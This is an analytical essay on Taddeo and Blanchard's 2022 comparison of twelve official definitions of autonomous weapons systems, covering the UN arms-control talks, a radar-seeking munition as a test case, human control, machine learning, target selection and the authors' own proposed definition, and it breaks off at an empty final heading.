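# Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison of official definitions of autonomous weapons systems

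## Twelve official definitions, 2012 to 2020

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can find and attack targets without a human choosing each one. States have discussed whether to ban or regulate such weapons since 2014 without agreeing on which weapons the term covers. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compare twelve definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* in August 2022. Ten of the definitions come from states, one from NATO and one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war. Both Taddeo and Blanchard worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Taddeo also worked at the Oxford Internet Institute.

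By August 2020, thirty states had reportedly endorsed a pre-emptive ban on AWS. Unless those states share an understanding of what an AWS is, nobody can tell which weapons the ban would cover, let alone enforce it. Taddeo and Blanchard took up this problem. They use AWS for the whole category and lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the term in the UN talks, for the subset meant to use force against people, though many official texts do not distinguish between the two.

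### The talks, 2012 to 2019

Philosophers and roboticists were already arguing about AWS in the 2000s, but the debate grew much livelier after two documents appeared in November 2012. On 19 November the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. On 21 November the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch called the directive the first policy from any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive made "select and engage" the debate's stock phrase for picking out a target and using force against it.

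States discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its members began holding informal expert meetings on LAWS in 2014. In December 2016, as Lawfare reported, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and works by consensus. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Delegations agree that any AWS must comply with IHL but disagree about whether a machine can do so.

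Delegations discussed a definition from the start. In 2014 many thought it premature to write one, though some elements, such as selecting and engaging a target without human intervention, already seemed relevant to them. By 2016, according to *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), they had reached a form of consensus that a final definition was out of reach but that a provisional one would be enough for discussion. The GGE encouraged work on a provisional definition in 2017. Some delegations thought even that unhelpful, and the United States, in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), told the group that it did not need a definition because a general understanding of the characteristics of LAWS would be enough. The GGE calls the exercise "characterization", which is compatible with that view because it commits nobody to a legal definition.

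The meeting of April 2018 shows how far apart the delegations were. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records disagreement about whether LAWS already existed and whether lethality belonged in the description. Delegations also discussed whether a "stop button" mattered, and how far a system had to be able to learn. The summary lists four possible ways to proceed:

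- sort the characteristics that matter to the treaty from those that do not;
- build a master list and test each entry against technical, legal or political criteria;
- ask which decisions pass to machines and who answers for them;
- start from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

The summary records the view that the disputed points could wait because the group did not need to agree on every characteristic at the start.

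In its 2018 report, the GGE warned against setting a general threshold of autonomy on technical criteria alone, since autonomy is a spectrum and one weapon can have different degrees of it in different functions. In 2019 the group agreed that autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target were among the essential characteristics of the weapons it was discussing. It also listed possible further characteristics, including self-adaptation, predictability and the ability to redefine goals, without choosing among them. Lethality was still one of the most contested elements, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*.

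The difficulty was partly strategic. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a 2017 warning from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that supporters and opponents of AWS would each push for a definition that served their interests.

### The twelve texts

The table gives the decisive wording of each definition as Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce it. The definitions appear in order of how much they cover, and those too general to identify a weapon come last.

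| State or body | Date | Decisive wording |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | 2012 | Once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention"; includes systems that an operator can override |
| ICRC | 2016 | "Any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets |
| Switzerland | 2016 | Performs tasks that IHL governs, "in partial or full replacement of a human", notably in targeting |
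| Norway | 2017 | "would search for, identify and attack targets, including human beings", with no operator intervening; excludes highly automatic weapons with tight limits of space and time |
| Netherlands | 2017 | Selects and engages targets "matching certain predefined criteria" after a human decision to deploy, in an attack that "cannot be stopped by human intervention" |
| Germany | 2020 | "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment" |
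| France | 2016 | "a total absence of human supervision"; the systems "do not currently exist" |
| United Kingdom | 2016, 2018 | "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" |
| China | 2018 | Five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, "impossibility for termination", "indiscriminate effect" and "evolution" |
| NATO | 2020 | "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters" |
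| Canada | 2018 | Can "independently compose and select among various courses of action" |
| Israel | 2018 | LAWS "will always be utilized by humans" and do not decide anything |

The US and ICRC definitions are functional, meaning that they classify a weapon by what it does on its own, regardless of how intelligent it is. The ICRC's two critical functions are selecting a target, which covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and attacking it, which covers any use of force against it. Both definitions include weapons that armies already own. The ICRC wants this because existing weapons can help to show what makes autonomy acceptable in some cases and worrying in others. Switzerland, Norway and the Netherlands start from much the same functions, but Norway and the Netherlands add conditions, so fewer weapons qualify.

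Germany, France, the UK and China require far more of a weapon before they call it autonomous. In its 2016 statement the UK described a machine that understands what a commander intends and, more importantly, why. This formula is older than the dates in the table. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Wyatt finds "higher level intent and direction" in a British definition from 2011. France requires the weapon to have no link of any kind with the chain of command, and expects that it would probably learn for itself. For China, autonomy means the absence of human intervention and control throughout a task, and "evolution" means learning that takes the device beyond human expectations. The French and Chinese texts make the absence of human control part of the meaning of autonomy, a confusion that Taddeo and Blanchard criticise.

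The NATO entry comes from a general glossary and covers autonomous systems of every kind. Taddeo and Blanchard find it too loose even for that purpose. "Desired goals" could be those of an alliance, a commander or the machine, and "situational awareness" could cover the immediate area or the whole war. Canada's wording is also too loose, since a self-driving supply truck could satisfy it. Israel's text is a statement about vocabulary and gives no criteria for classifying a weapon.

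### A radar-seeking munition under each definition

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. A crew might launch one towards enemy territory, where it circles until a radar switches on and then dives into the radar. The crew has chosen the area, the time and the kind of target, but does not know which radar the munition will strike, if any.

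Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, describe how existing weapons recognise large objects such as radars and tanks by using software to compare the incoming signal with a database of signatures. The same software cannot assess the object's surroundings, for example whether civilians are nearby.

Under the US definition the munition is an AWS, because it selects and engages targets after activation and no operator has picked the individual target. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The munition would be semi-autonomous if the crew had located a particular radar and timed the launch so that the seeker would probably detect only that one. A lawyer might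 argue that "every radar in this valley" is a specific target group too, since the glossary does not define the phrase. The classification matters because the 2012 directive required two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an AWS that used explosive force in this way, before development and again before fielding.

The ICRC's definition covers the munition more clearly, because the munition itself searches for, identifies and attacks targets. Switzerland's does too, because the munition replaces a human in part of the targeting cycle. Whether Norway's definition covers it would depend on the mission. A few minutes over a small area of sea might count as tight limits of space and time, but hours over a province would not.

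Under the Dutch definition, the munition is an AWS only if its crew cannot abort the attack. This is ambiguous because the crew may be able to recall the munition while it circles but not once it dives, and the definition does not specify when the "attack" begins. The US definition avoids the problem by including systems that an operator can override.

The munition falls outside the British definition because it only compares signals and cannot understand what its commander wants or why. British doctrine would class it as automated, meaning that it follows predefined rules to a predictable result. The UK held that such weapons "are not, and should not be, part of this discussion", as quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021). The munition falls outside Germany's definition because humans decided to employ it. It also does not fit France's description of future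 systems that would adapt to their surroundings and could select targets outside the criteria in their programming, because it only ever looks for radars. This is true even of a version with no radio, which might seem to meet the French condition that there be no link to the chain of command.

China's definition excludes the munition for several reasons. The munition does not learn, it does not attack regardless of target, and if it has an abort command, termination is possible. Any one of these may be enough to exclude it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads the five characteristics, which China restated in 2022, as cumulative, so a weapon lacking any one of them escapes prohibition. Wyatt similarly argues that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself, would fall outside the definition because a human overseer can override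 it. He also doubts that any state would deploy a weapon it could not switch off.

NATO's wording is inconclusive, although its companion definition of an "automated system", one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, seems to fit better.

### What a high threshold permits

A government that adopts a demanding definition can renounce AWS without giving anything up. The UK stated that it had no plans to develop or acquire them, and by its own definition there was nothing to acquire. The British campaign group Article 36 objected in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that such statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on increasingly autonomous British weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard generalise this criticism. They argue that a definition centred on futuristic machines draws attention away from the legal and ethical problems of weapons that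 exist or soon will. It also makes any ban ineffective, because the ban would cover only hypothetical systems. Real systems are left in a grey area or put in the familiar category "automatic", where nobody asks the hard questions about them.

The British debate had already become circular by then. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI found the UK's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and, according to UNA-UK, thought it hampered attempts to agree on an international one. When a peer raised the matter in April 2019, the government pointed out that the GGE had not agreed on a definition.

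China's position in April 2018 raises the same suspicion. Its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that it meant only their use. Kania (2018) noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. She thought that a ban on weapons with the five characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the development of everything else.

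This argument depends partly on a forecast. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that AI systems did not have the understanding described in the British definition and were very unlikely to gain it. If a machine could reliably act on the purpose behind a loosely worded order, it would arguably meet the British test, and the promise not to build one would begin to restrict what Britain could build. The French requirement does not depend on this forecast, because armies have every reason not to isolate a weapon totally from the chain of command, however good the technology gets.

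There is still a serious case for a high threshold, made most fully in the Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018). Russia argued that a definition based only on identifying a target and ordering the strike would cover highly automated systems already in service. In its view, those systems comply with IHL, often outperform human operators, and can reduce the risk to civilians by making strikes more accurate. Defining LAWS by these functions, it argued, would imply that machines should not perform them. Even if one doubts Russia's motives, the argument has force for a weapon like the Phalanx, which has to react faster than a sailor can. It would be hard to get the states that own such weapons to consent to a treaty that appeared to threaten their use.

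*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* reports another point from Brazil that supports this side. Earlier bans concerned weapons that had existed for decades, and negotiators could manage without a precise definition because everybody knew what the weapons did. Negotiators have no such shared experience of LAWS, so they have to rely more on the definition's wording. Taddeo and Blanchard concede that a forward-looking definition may let regulation get ahead of technology, but they call the approach paternalistic and worry that it could hamper innovation.

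Much of this dispute depends on what the definition is for. A narrow definition is defensible if it sets the scope of a ban, because few people want to outlaw every weapon that the ICRC's wording covers. The ICRC never proposed such a ban. It uses its broad definition to decide which weapons need examining, and leaves open which of them are acceptable. The GGE drew the same distinction in 2017, when it encouraged a working definition that would not prejudge which systems states might later regulate. The UK went further than the case for a narrow ban requires by using its threshold to keep existing weapons out of the discussion. On that point, the criticism from Article 36 and from Taddeo and Blanchard seems right.

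Article 36 welcomed a 2018 Ministry of Defence note that described autonomy as a matter of degree, and advised the UK government not to rush into a new definition. It thought the government should instead explain what human control it intended to keep over the choice of targets.

### Limits of the sample

Taddeo and Blanchard say they took definitions that states had endorsed or that appeared in official documents, but they do not describe a search or give criteria for inclusion. They quote Russia's argument against a preventive ban but leave out its definition, which was available from April 2018. The Russian defence ministry defined an AWS as unmanned equipment "that is not a munition" and that works autonomously, under remote control or both. This definition would include remotely piloted drones and exclude the radar-seeking munition simply because it is a munition. No definition in the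 table sets the same boundary.

More material was easy to find in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, which lists a proposed definition from Ireland, a paper by Estonia and Finland on categories of LAWS, and the GGE chair's compilation of definitions that delegations had put forward.

The comparison is also geographically uneven. It covers ten states, seven of them NATO members, whereas Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 meeting. China and Israel are the only Asian states included, and there are none from Africa or Latin America, although the report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2018) lists the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement among the participants.

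Several of the texts are not official definitions of AWS. Canada has no official definition, and the table gives the wording its defence department uses. Norway said that it had not settled on a legal definition, Switzerland's comes from an informal working paper, and NATO's is not about weapons. The UK adopted the NATO definition without dropping its own. Taddeo and Blanchard's entry for China also includes a 2011 definition from the Chinese military, which they present as a definition of LAWS. Kania, their source for the wording, presents it as the dictionary entry for an "artificial intelligence weapon". The sample is good evidence that official definitions diverge widely, but much weaker evidence of how common any one view is among states.

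## What the 2022 comparison found: autonomy, control, adaptation and purpose

Taddeo and Blanchard find four characteristics that recur in the twelve definitions: autonomy, adapting capabilities, human intervention and control, and purpose of use. They think that these are the right things to look for in an AWS, but that the official texts sometimes describe them misleadingly.

### Autonomy and control

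Human intervention means acting on a weapon while it carries out a task, for example by approving a target. Human control is wider and includes supervising the weapon, being able to stop it, and deciding whether to deploy it and what to let it do. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that an autonomous weapon works without intervention, but they object to definitions, such as France's, that also require an absence of control. They read Germany's definition as only about intervention. That seems generous, because the German wording excludes humans from decisions about a weapon's employment, and Taddeo and Blanchard themselves count the decision to deploy as a form of control.

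Taddeo and Blanchard's main claim is that a weapon can act entirely by itself and still be under human control. For instance, nobody intervenes when the radar-seeking munition dives, but its crew decided where and when to launch it and what kind of target it would attack.

Taddeo and Blanchard give three reasons for distinguishing the two concepts. The first is clarity, since automation makes intervention unnecessary but does not make control impossible. They say the US directive gets this right because it includes a category of "human-supervised" autonomous weapons.

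Their second reason is that most of the dispute is about how much control people ought to keep, a moral and political question that the capabilities of machines do not settle. If states treat this question separately, they can choose which decisions to reserve for people without having to predict how autonomous the weapons will become.

The third reason is a reply to Russia. In 2017 Russia acknowledged that states had sometimes banned weapons before anyone built them, but argued that this was no precedent for LAWS, a much wider and more complex class that people understood only roughly. Taddeo and Blanchard see this as using the lack of fully autonomous weapons to avoid discussing regulation. Once control is a separate question, states can discuss it for weapons they already own. This is a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to regulate yet, but a weaker one to Russia's point that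 LAWS are poorly understood, because negotiators who do not know how future weapons will work may not know what kind of control will be practical.

Using "control" so broadly is also risky. For *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, Conn (2016) interviewed Heather Roff, a researcher who has advised the UN meetings on these weapons. Roff mentioned what the British defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem, in which a plane leaves its hangar and goes to war on its own initiative. Nobody expects this to happen, and Roff agreed that humans will always decide to use these systems, but she thought that talking about a human "in the loop" avoids the difficulties with autonomy. If the decision to deploy is enough, every weapon is under human control and there is nothing left to discuss. The distinction is useful only when people specify which kind of control they mean.

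Taddeo and Blanchard leave that to later ethical work, but they cite two schemes. Amoroso and Tamburrini set out what human control is for:

- As a "fail-safe actor", a human helps to prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive damage.
- As an "accountability attractor", a human can be held legally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a "moral agency enactor", a human ensures that no machine takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies or property.

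The other scheme is about where to apply control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote with the ICRC, proposes limits on the weapon itself (such as the types of target it may attack), limits on where it operates, and rules for how humans and the machine interact. These measures are meant to reduce or compensate for the unpredictability that autonomy introduces.

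Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement of moral agency is hard to reconcile with the claim that full autonomy and control are compatible. A commander can guard against malfunctions by keeping the mission short and the area small, and can answer for the result. But if the weapon then selects which person to kill, a human has kept that decision only if choosing a category of target counts as deciding about each member of it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the debate should shift from defining AWS to specifying what human control has to include.

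### Weapons that learn

Adapting capabilities allow a system to change its behaviour in response to experience. Taddeo and Blanchard find them only in the French and Chinese definitions, and consider their absence from the others a serious gap because AWS increasingly rely on machine learning. An AWS can work without adapting. For example, a gun can follow a fixed rule to fire whenever a sensor detects an incoming object, but it cannot plan a different action when its surroundings change. Armed forces are replacing such systems with AI-based ones and investing in machine learning that recognises objects, faces and behaviour.

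France expects LAWS to learn because nobody can program a weapon in advance for every situation it might meet, particularly in a city. In its 2016 paper, France accepts that a weapon that goes beyond its programmed criteria would be unpredictable. Such a weapon also makes responsibility harder to assign, since neither the programmer nor the commander chose the rule it followed.

Learning also complicates legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers therefore have to understand the weapon and foresee its effects, mainly by testing it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out in 2017 that a system that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system that was verified. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous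 Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use an AWS whose behaviour and effects nobody can sufficiently foresee. They leave open how reviewers should evaluate unpredictability in advance.

The review problem that the UN institute described affects only weapons that keep learning in the field, so it is narrower than Taddeo and Blanchard's discussion suggests. The target-recognition projects they mention do not have to keep learning. A developer can train an image-recognition system and freeze it before the review. The system then stays the same after approval, though it may still make mistakes that testing did not reveal.

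Their count of two also depends on what "adapting" means. Canada's definition describes systems that compose their own courses of action from their understanding of the situation, which a gun with a fixed rule cannot do. Under NATO's definition, an autonomous system acts on "acquired knowledge", which could mean lessons from earlier missions or just recent sensor data. The UK told the 2016 expert meeting that an autonomous system would not merely follow a pattern of rules and could be unpredictable. If adapting means adjusting a plan to circumstances, Canada and the UK belong on the list, and probably NATO does too. If it means learning, so that the weapon changes the rules it plans by, the count of two is right. Even then, France says only that LAWS would "most likely" learn, so only China's definition requires learning.

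Taddeo and Blanchard criticise even the US and ICRC definitions, which they consider the most comprehensive, for not mentioning learning. This omission may do little harm to the definitions' coverage, because both include any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, whether or not it learns. However, they lack a warning that weapons that learn raise extra problems. Making learning a requirement, as China does, narrows coverage far more than leaving it out.

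### What "select" means

Most of the definitions leave the weapon's purpose implicit in the word "weapon". By Taddeo and Blanchard's count, the definitions from Canada, Israel, Germany and the UK, along with NATO's general one, state no specific purpose. France and China refer to lethal force. The remaining five refer to selecting and engaging targets or something similar. Taddeo and Blanchard complain that none of the twelve specifies which targeting steps the machine performs. This is unfair to the ICRC, which breaks selection down into steps, but it is true of the US definition.

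Roff put the problem to Conn as a question: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" If selecting a target does not include detecting it, readers may assume that a human does the detecting, and nobody asks how well a machine would do it. Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, works through what "select" could mean:

- It could mean scanning an area for a particular radar signature or face. Roff says the weapon is then hunting for a target that a human has already selected, so it is automatic.
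- It could mean merely sensing a target. Cruise missiles, torpedoes and sea mines would then be autonomous, which she thinks hardly any state would accept.
- It could mean choosing among a range of objects or people. Roff reserves "autonomous" for weapons that do this, and thinks they would have to learn and change their sub-goals while deployed.

Few existing weapons come near her standard. Roff compiled a database of 284 weapons systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries. Conn reports that Roff found most "smart" weapons scored highly on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or make plans.

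Her standard also depends on who counts as having selected the target. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), Roff considered a future weapon that learns from training data. The US directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its targets, but the 2012 version did not define "operator". The operator could be the airman who pushes the button, the commander who gives the order or the programmer who supplied the data. If the programmer counts as the operator, an army could call almost any learning weapon semi-autonomous.

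In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, draws on military doctrine to argue that selecting a target is a process with many stages rather than a single choice. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, analysts find a possible target and build up a file on it. Others check the intelligence, assess whether an attack would be lawful and set priorities. A commander approves the target, and the people carrying out the attack then confirm that the object they are about to strike is the approved one. A machine could in principle do any of these jobs, but no existing system does them all. Even with a genuinely autonomous weapon, humans choose the category of target, build the profile the weapon looks for and decide how closely an object must match it.

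"Identify" is no clearer than "select". Sari finds five senses of it in the UN debates: detecting that something is there (the weakest sense), confirming that it is the one intended target, matching it to a stored profile, drawing up that profile beforehand, and judging that the object is a lawful target. He proposes reading "select" broadly enough to include identification, then asking which tasks humans do before launch and which the weapon does afterwards. If a definition lists the functions separately and requires autonomy in all of them, a state could have a human approve one step as a formality and claim that the weapon is not autonomous.

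On this view, selecting a target includes detecting it, which answers Roff's question. But detection alone does not make a weapon autonomous, because the weapon must also do enough of the remaining work to settle on a particular target. Sari and Roff therefore disagree about the Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking munition. Roff classifies a weapon that hunts for a programmed radar signature as automatic. Sari argues that the Harpy selects its targets, because its operators fix only the category and the munition finds the individual radar.

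Sari's test looks easier to apply, since investigators could establish whether a crew had a particular radar in mind but would struggle to establish whether a machine "truly" chose. But he supports excluding weapons when humans have determined the "specific target or group of targets", a phrase as open to argument as the similar one in the US directive.

The distinction between a category and an individual target has legal consequences. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object under attack. A crew that launches a Harpy without knowing of any specific radar has no object to verify yet, so part of the verification is left to the munition. The ICRC holds that machines cannot take over legal judgements, and that users must assess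 all possible strikes when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that this position, applied consistently, would make every AWS unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe.

The ICRC has a reasonable answer for the Harpy. If the area is small and only enemy air defences use the signals in the munition's library, the crew can judge every likely strike in advance. This would be much harder with Sari's other example, modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. Its manufacturer says the bomb learns what a type of target looks like before the strike. The pilot normally assigns each bomb its target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle, ranks what it finds and attacks. It would rely on learned visual features, which are only a proxy for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target. If it could also adjust those features itself, it would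 be partly rewriting the description of what it may attack.

### Lethality

Taddeo and Blanchard treat LAWS as a subset of AWS because armies can also use autonomous weapons to damage or destroy objects. This lets them consider more technologies and uses than the term LAWS, used in the UN talks, suggests. Problems of control, responsibility and predictability arise for all AWS and are more serious when the target is a person. They see respect for human dignity and military virtue (the moral qualities expected of soldiers) as the two problems specific to lethal use.

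People who object to AWS on grounds of dignity think a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it could one day distinguish soldiers from civilians reliably enough to satisfy IHL. In a 2019 policy note calling for a ban on using AWS to target people, Article 36 similarly argued that such weapons reduce people to data that match a profile, and that nobody may be able to give adequate reasons for choosing a particular victim. It also warned that profiles could use age or sex as a proxy for being a fighter, so that civilian men of military age lose protection.

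Several states and the ICRC nevertheless think the word "lethal" should not define the scope of regulation. Boulanin and colleagues agree that it is superfluous and misleading, because lethality depends on how people use a weapon rather than on its design, and a weapon can do serious harm without killing anyone. Article 36 adds the ICRC's point that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside or near them. It therefore wanted rules for other AWS alongside its proposed ban, and criticised a 2019 German army paper that suggested banning a narrow class of lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough.

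Taddeo and Blanchard avoid part of this problem by making AWS the main category, so a weapon does not have to be lethal to count. They are less consistent about the subset, LAWS, which they first describe as AWS for deploying lethal force but formally define in terms of force against human beings. An autonomous weapon that fired rubber bullets at a crowd would meet the formal definition without being meant to kill. A missile that picks out a crewed tank may not meet it, because its target is an object, although it will probably kill the crew. If the objection is that no machine should decide who dies, it is hard to see why that would apply to a soldier on foot but not to the soldiers in the tank.

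## The definition the authors proposed, and objections to it

After criticising the official texts, Taddeo and Blanchard wrote a definition of their own. It consists of one very long sentence and two short ones, and has these parts:

- An AWS is an artificial agent that can change "its own internal states" to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening.
- It may also be able to change its own transition rules without another agent intervening.
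- Its users deploy it to exert kinetic force (physical force, such as that of a bullet or a blast) against an object or a human being.
- For this purpose it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent intervening.
- After deployment it can operate with or without human control.

A lethal AWS is one whose goal is to exert kinetic force against human beings. Functions such as movement do not affect whether a weapon is an AWS, so one that selects and attacks targets by itself qualifies even if a human steers it.

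### The agent theory behind it

An internal state is the configuration of an artificial agent at a given moment, and a transition rule determines which state comes next. The radar-seeking munition is in one state while it circles and in another when it dives. Its rule is to dive when a signal matches its library. If it learned from its misses to require a closer match, it would change its transition rule.

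Much of this vocabulary comes from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Their agents are interactive, meaning that they and their environment can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that they can change state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that they can change the rules by which they change state. Taddeo and Blanchard suggest reading this account as a more specific version of one by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. In that earlier account, an autonomous agent tends towards certain results, interprets information about its surroundings and selects which stimuli to attend to. Its behaviour also depends on internal states that develop partly by their own principles.

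Taddeo and Blanchard use these ideas to sort agents into successive levels. An automatic agent reacts to a preset trigger and pursues no goal. An automated agent pursues a goal and adjusts its actions to feedback. An autonomous agent changes its internal states without another agent's direct intervention, and an adapting agent can also change its transition rules. Some agents also make plans, but an AWS does not have to.

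It is hard to say where automated ends and autonomous begins. A thermostat adjusts the heating to the temperature without another agent intervening. It seems to be autonomous under Taddeo and Blanchard's wording, but it is not under Floridi and Sanders's, because it changes state only when the temperature changes. The definitions differ here because Taddeo and Blanchard replaced independence from stimuli with independence from other agents. Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) treats these as two separate relations, and a machine can have one without the other. Independence from other agents is more useful in a debate about human intervention, but it leaves almost nothing in the "automated" category.

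### Four test cases

The landmine is the only one of these cases that Taddeo and Blanchard explicitly classify. They call it automatic, and therefore not an AWS, because a specific trigger such as a footstep causes the explosion. Their definition excludes it by requiring an AWS to be an agent with a goal. The clause about intervention does not exclude it, because no operator intervenes when a mine explodes.

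A sea mine that ignores the first five ships to pass and explodes under the sixth, so that minesweepers at the head of a convoy do not set it off, is harder to classify. Taddeo and Blanchard do not discuss such a mine, so any classification of it is an inference. Its count is an internal state that changes without an operator, but only when a ship passes, so Floridi and Sanders's criterion would exclude the mine. Oddly, a mine armed by a clock after a week would meet that criterion, because its state would change without any stimulus. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, the classification depends on whether the mine pursues a goal or merely carries out its designer's. The wording of the definition seems to include the mine, but their reasoning about landmines seems to exclude it.

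Taddeo and Blanchard come close to saying explicitly that their definition covers a rule-based gun that defends a ship. They write that rule-based and learning systems both qualify as autonomous. They do not mention the Phalanx, a gun of this kind, but it resembles their example of an AWS that fires by a fixed rule. However, a gun described in this way also reacts to a preset trigger, as a landmine does. The best way to distinguish the two is probably feedback, because a gun that follows a missile and corrects its aim is adjusting its actions towards a goal.

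The last case is a drone that finds targets by itself but waits for a human to approve each strike. Here too the classification is an inference. The drone is an AWS because the definition has "or" between "select" and "attack", so identifying the target is enough.

### "Or" and "and"

Read literally, the "or" in the definition makes it cover many weapons. Suppose a pilot assigns a missile to a particular aircraft and the missile then homes in on its own. Because it attacks without intervention, it counts as an AWS under the definition, even though a human chose the target. Taddeo and Blanchard are unlikely to want this result, because they praise the US directive for putting such weapons in a separate, semi-autonomous category.

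The word may be a slip. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, including Taddeo, quote the definition as "identify, select and attack" in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An earlier version that Taddeo and Blanchard used in other work also had "and", as does the UN group's text.

But if the weapon must select "and" attack without intervention, the definition is hard to reconcile with its last part, which allows humans to be "in the loop". Koniar (2024), in *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov* ("On the definition of autonomous weapon systems"), explains that in such a system a human actively chooses or confirms the target and the weapon waits for consent.

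One answer is to read the words "is able to" as referring to capability. A drone that could do everything alone would then be an AWS even when its operators have set it to wait for approval, while a drone that cannot fire without approval would not. This is probably the most sensible reading, though it classifies two drones differently even if they behave identically in service, and an inspector would have to examine their software to tell them apart. A good reason to treat them differently is that a change of settings could let the first drone fire without approval. Koniar similarly argues that a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor stops it is in effect fully autonomous if the supervisor dies.

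The best argument for keeping "or" is that it closes the loophole Sari described, in which a human approves one step as a formality. But it also makes the definition cover ordinary guided missiles. It would have fewer drawbacks to follow Sari in reading "select" broadly enough to include identification, and then to require that the weapon both select and attack.

### Adaptation and the yes-or-no line

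Under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, an AWS "may" be able to change its transition rules but doesn't have to be, so this clause doesn't affect which weapons count as AWS. This weakens their criticism of the US and the ICRC for leaving adaptation out of definitions that cover learning weapons anyway.

They would reply that a definition can also direct attention. They want a clear technical threshold below which an agent has no adapting capabilities, partly so that people do not attribute human qualities to it. The clause supplies this threshold by separating AWS that can change their rules from those that cannot. The distinction is useful, but a sentence of commentary attached to the ICRC's definition would make it equally well. The clause is also easy to misread. Koniar lists Taddeo and Blanchard among those who reserve the term AWS for weapons capable of learning, adaptation or emergent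 behaviour, although they state plainly that a rule-based system qualifies.

Taddeo and Blanchard say that autonomy, adaptation and control each lie on a continuum, but they also say that the ability to change internal states without intervention marks the start of autonomy "binarily". The two claims are compatible if this ability is a minimum and autonomy varies above it, as the words "at the very minimum" suggest. Even then, the thermostat example shows that the minimum is not easy to identify in a real machine. Koniar reports that some specialists see no line at all and regard autonomy as a more complicated form of automation.

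A deeper problem comes from the theory itself. Taddeo and Blanchard deny that assessments of autonomy are subjective or depend on context, as a British defence ministry note of 2018 had claimed. But Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features people choose to observe when they describe a system. For example, Taddeo and Blanchard count the weights of a neural network, the numbers it adjusts during training, as part of its internal state, so learning changes that state. To an observer who sees only the weapon's inputs and behaviour, however, the weights work as transition rules, which learning changes. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, cites later work by Taddeo when he describes learning weapons as able to "adjust their own internal states", the ability that the 2022 definition requires of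 every AWS.

One reply is that "relative" does not mean "subjective", because two engineers who agree on what to observe should agree on whether the machine changes its own state. But the definition does not specify what to observe, and governments that disagree about regulation would have a motive to choose differently. *Levels of abstraction and morality* also criticises Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, but it focuses mainly on their claim that machines can be moral agents. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition does not depend on that claim.

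### Kinetic force and lethal goals

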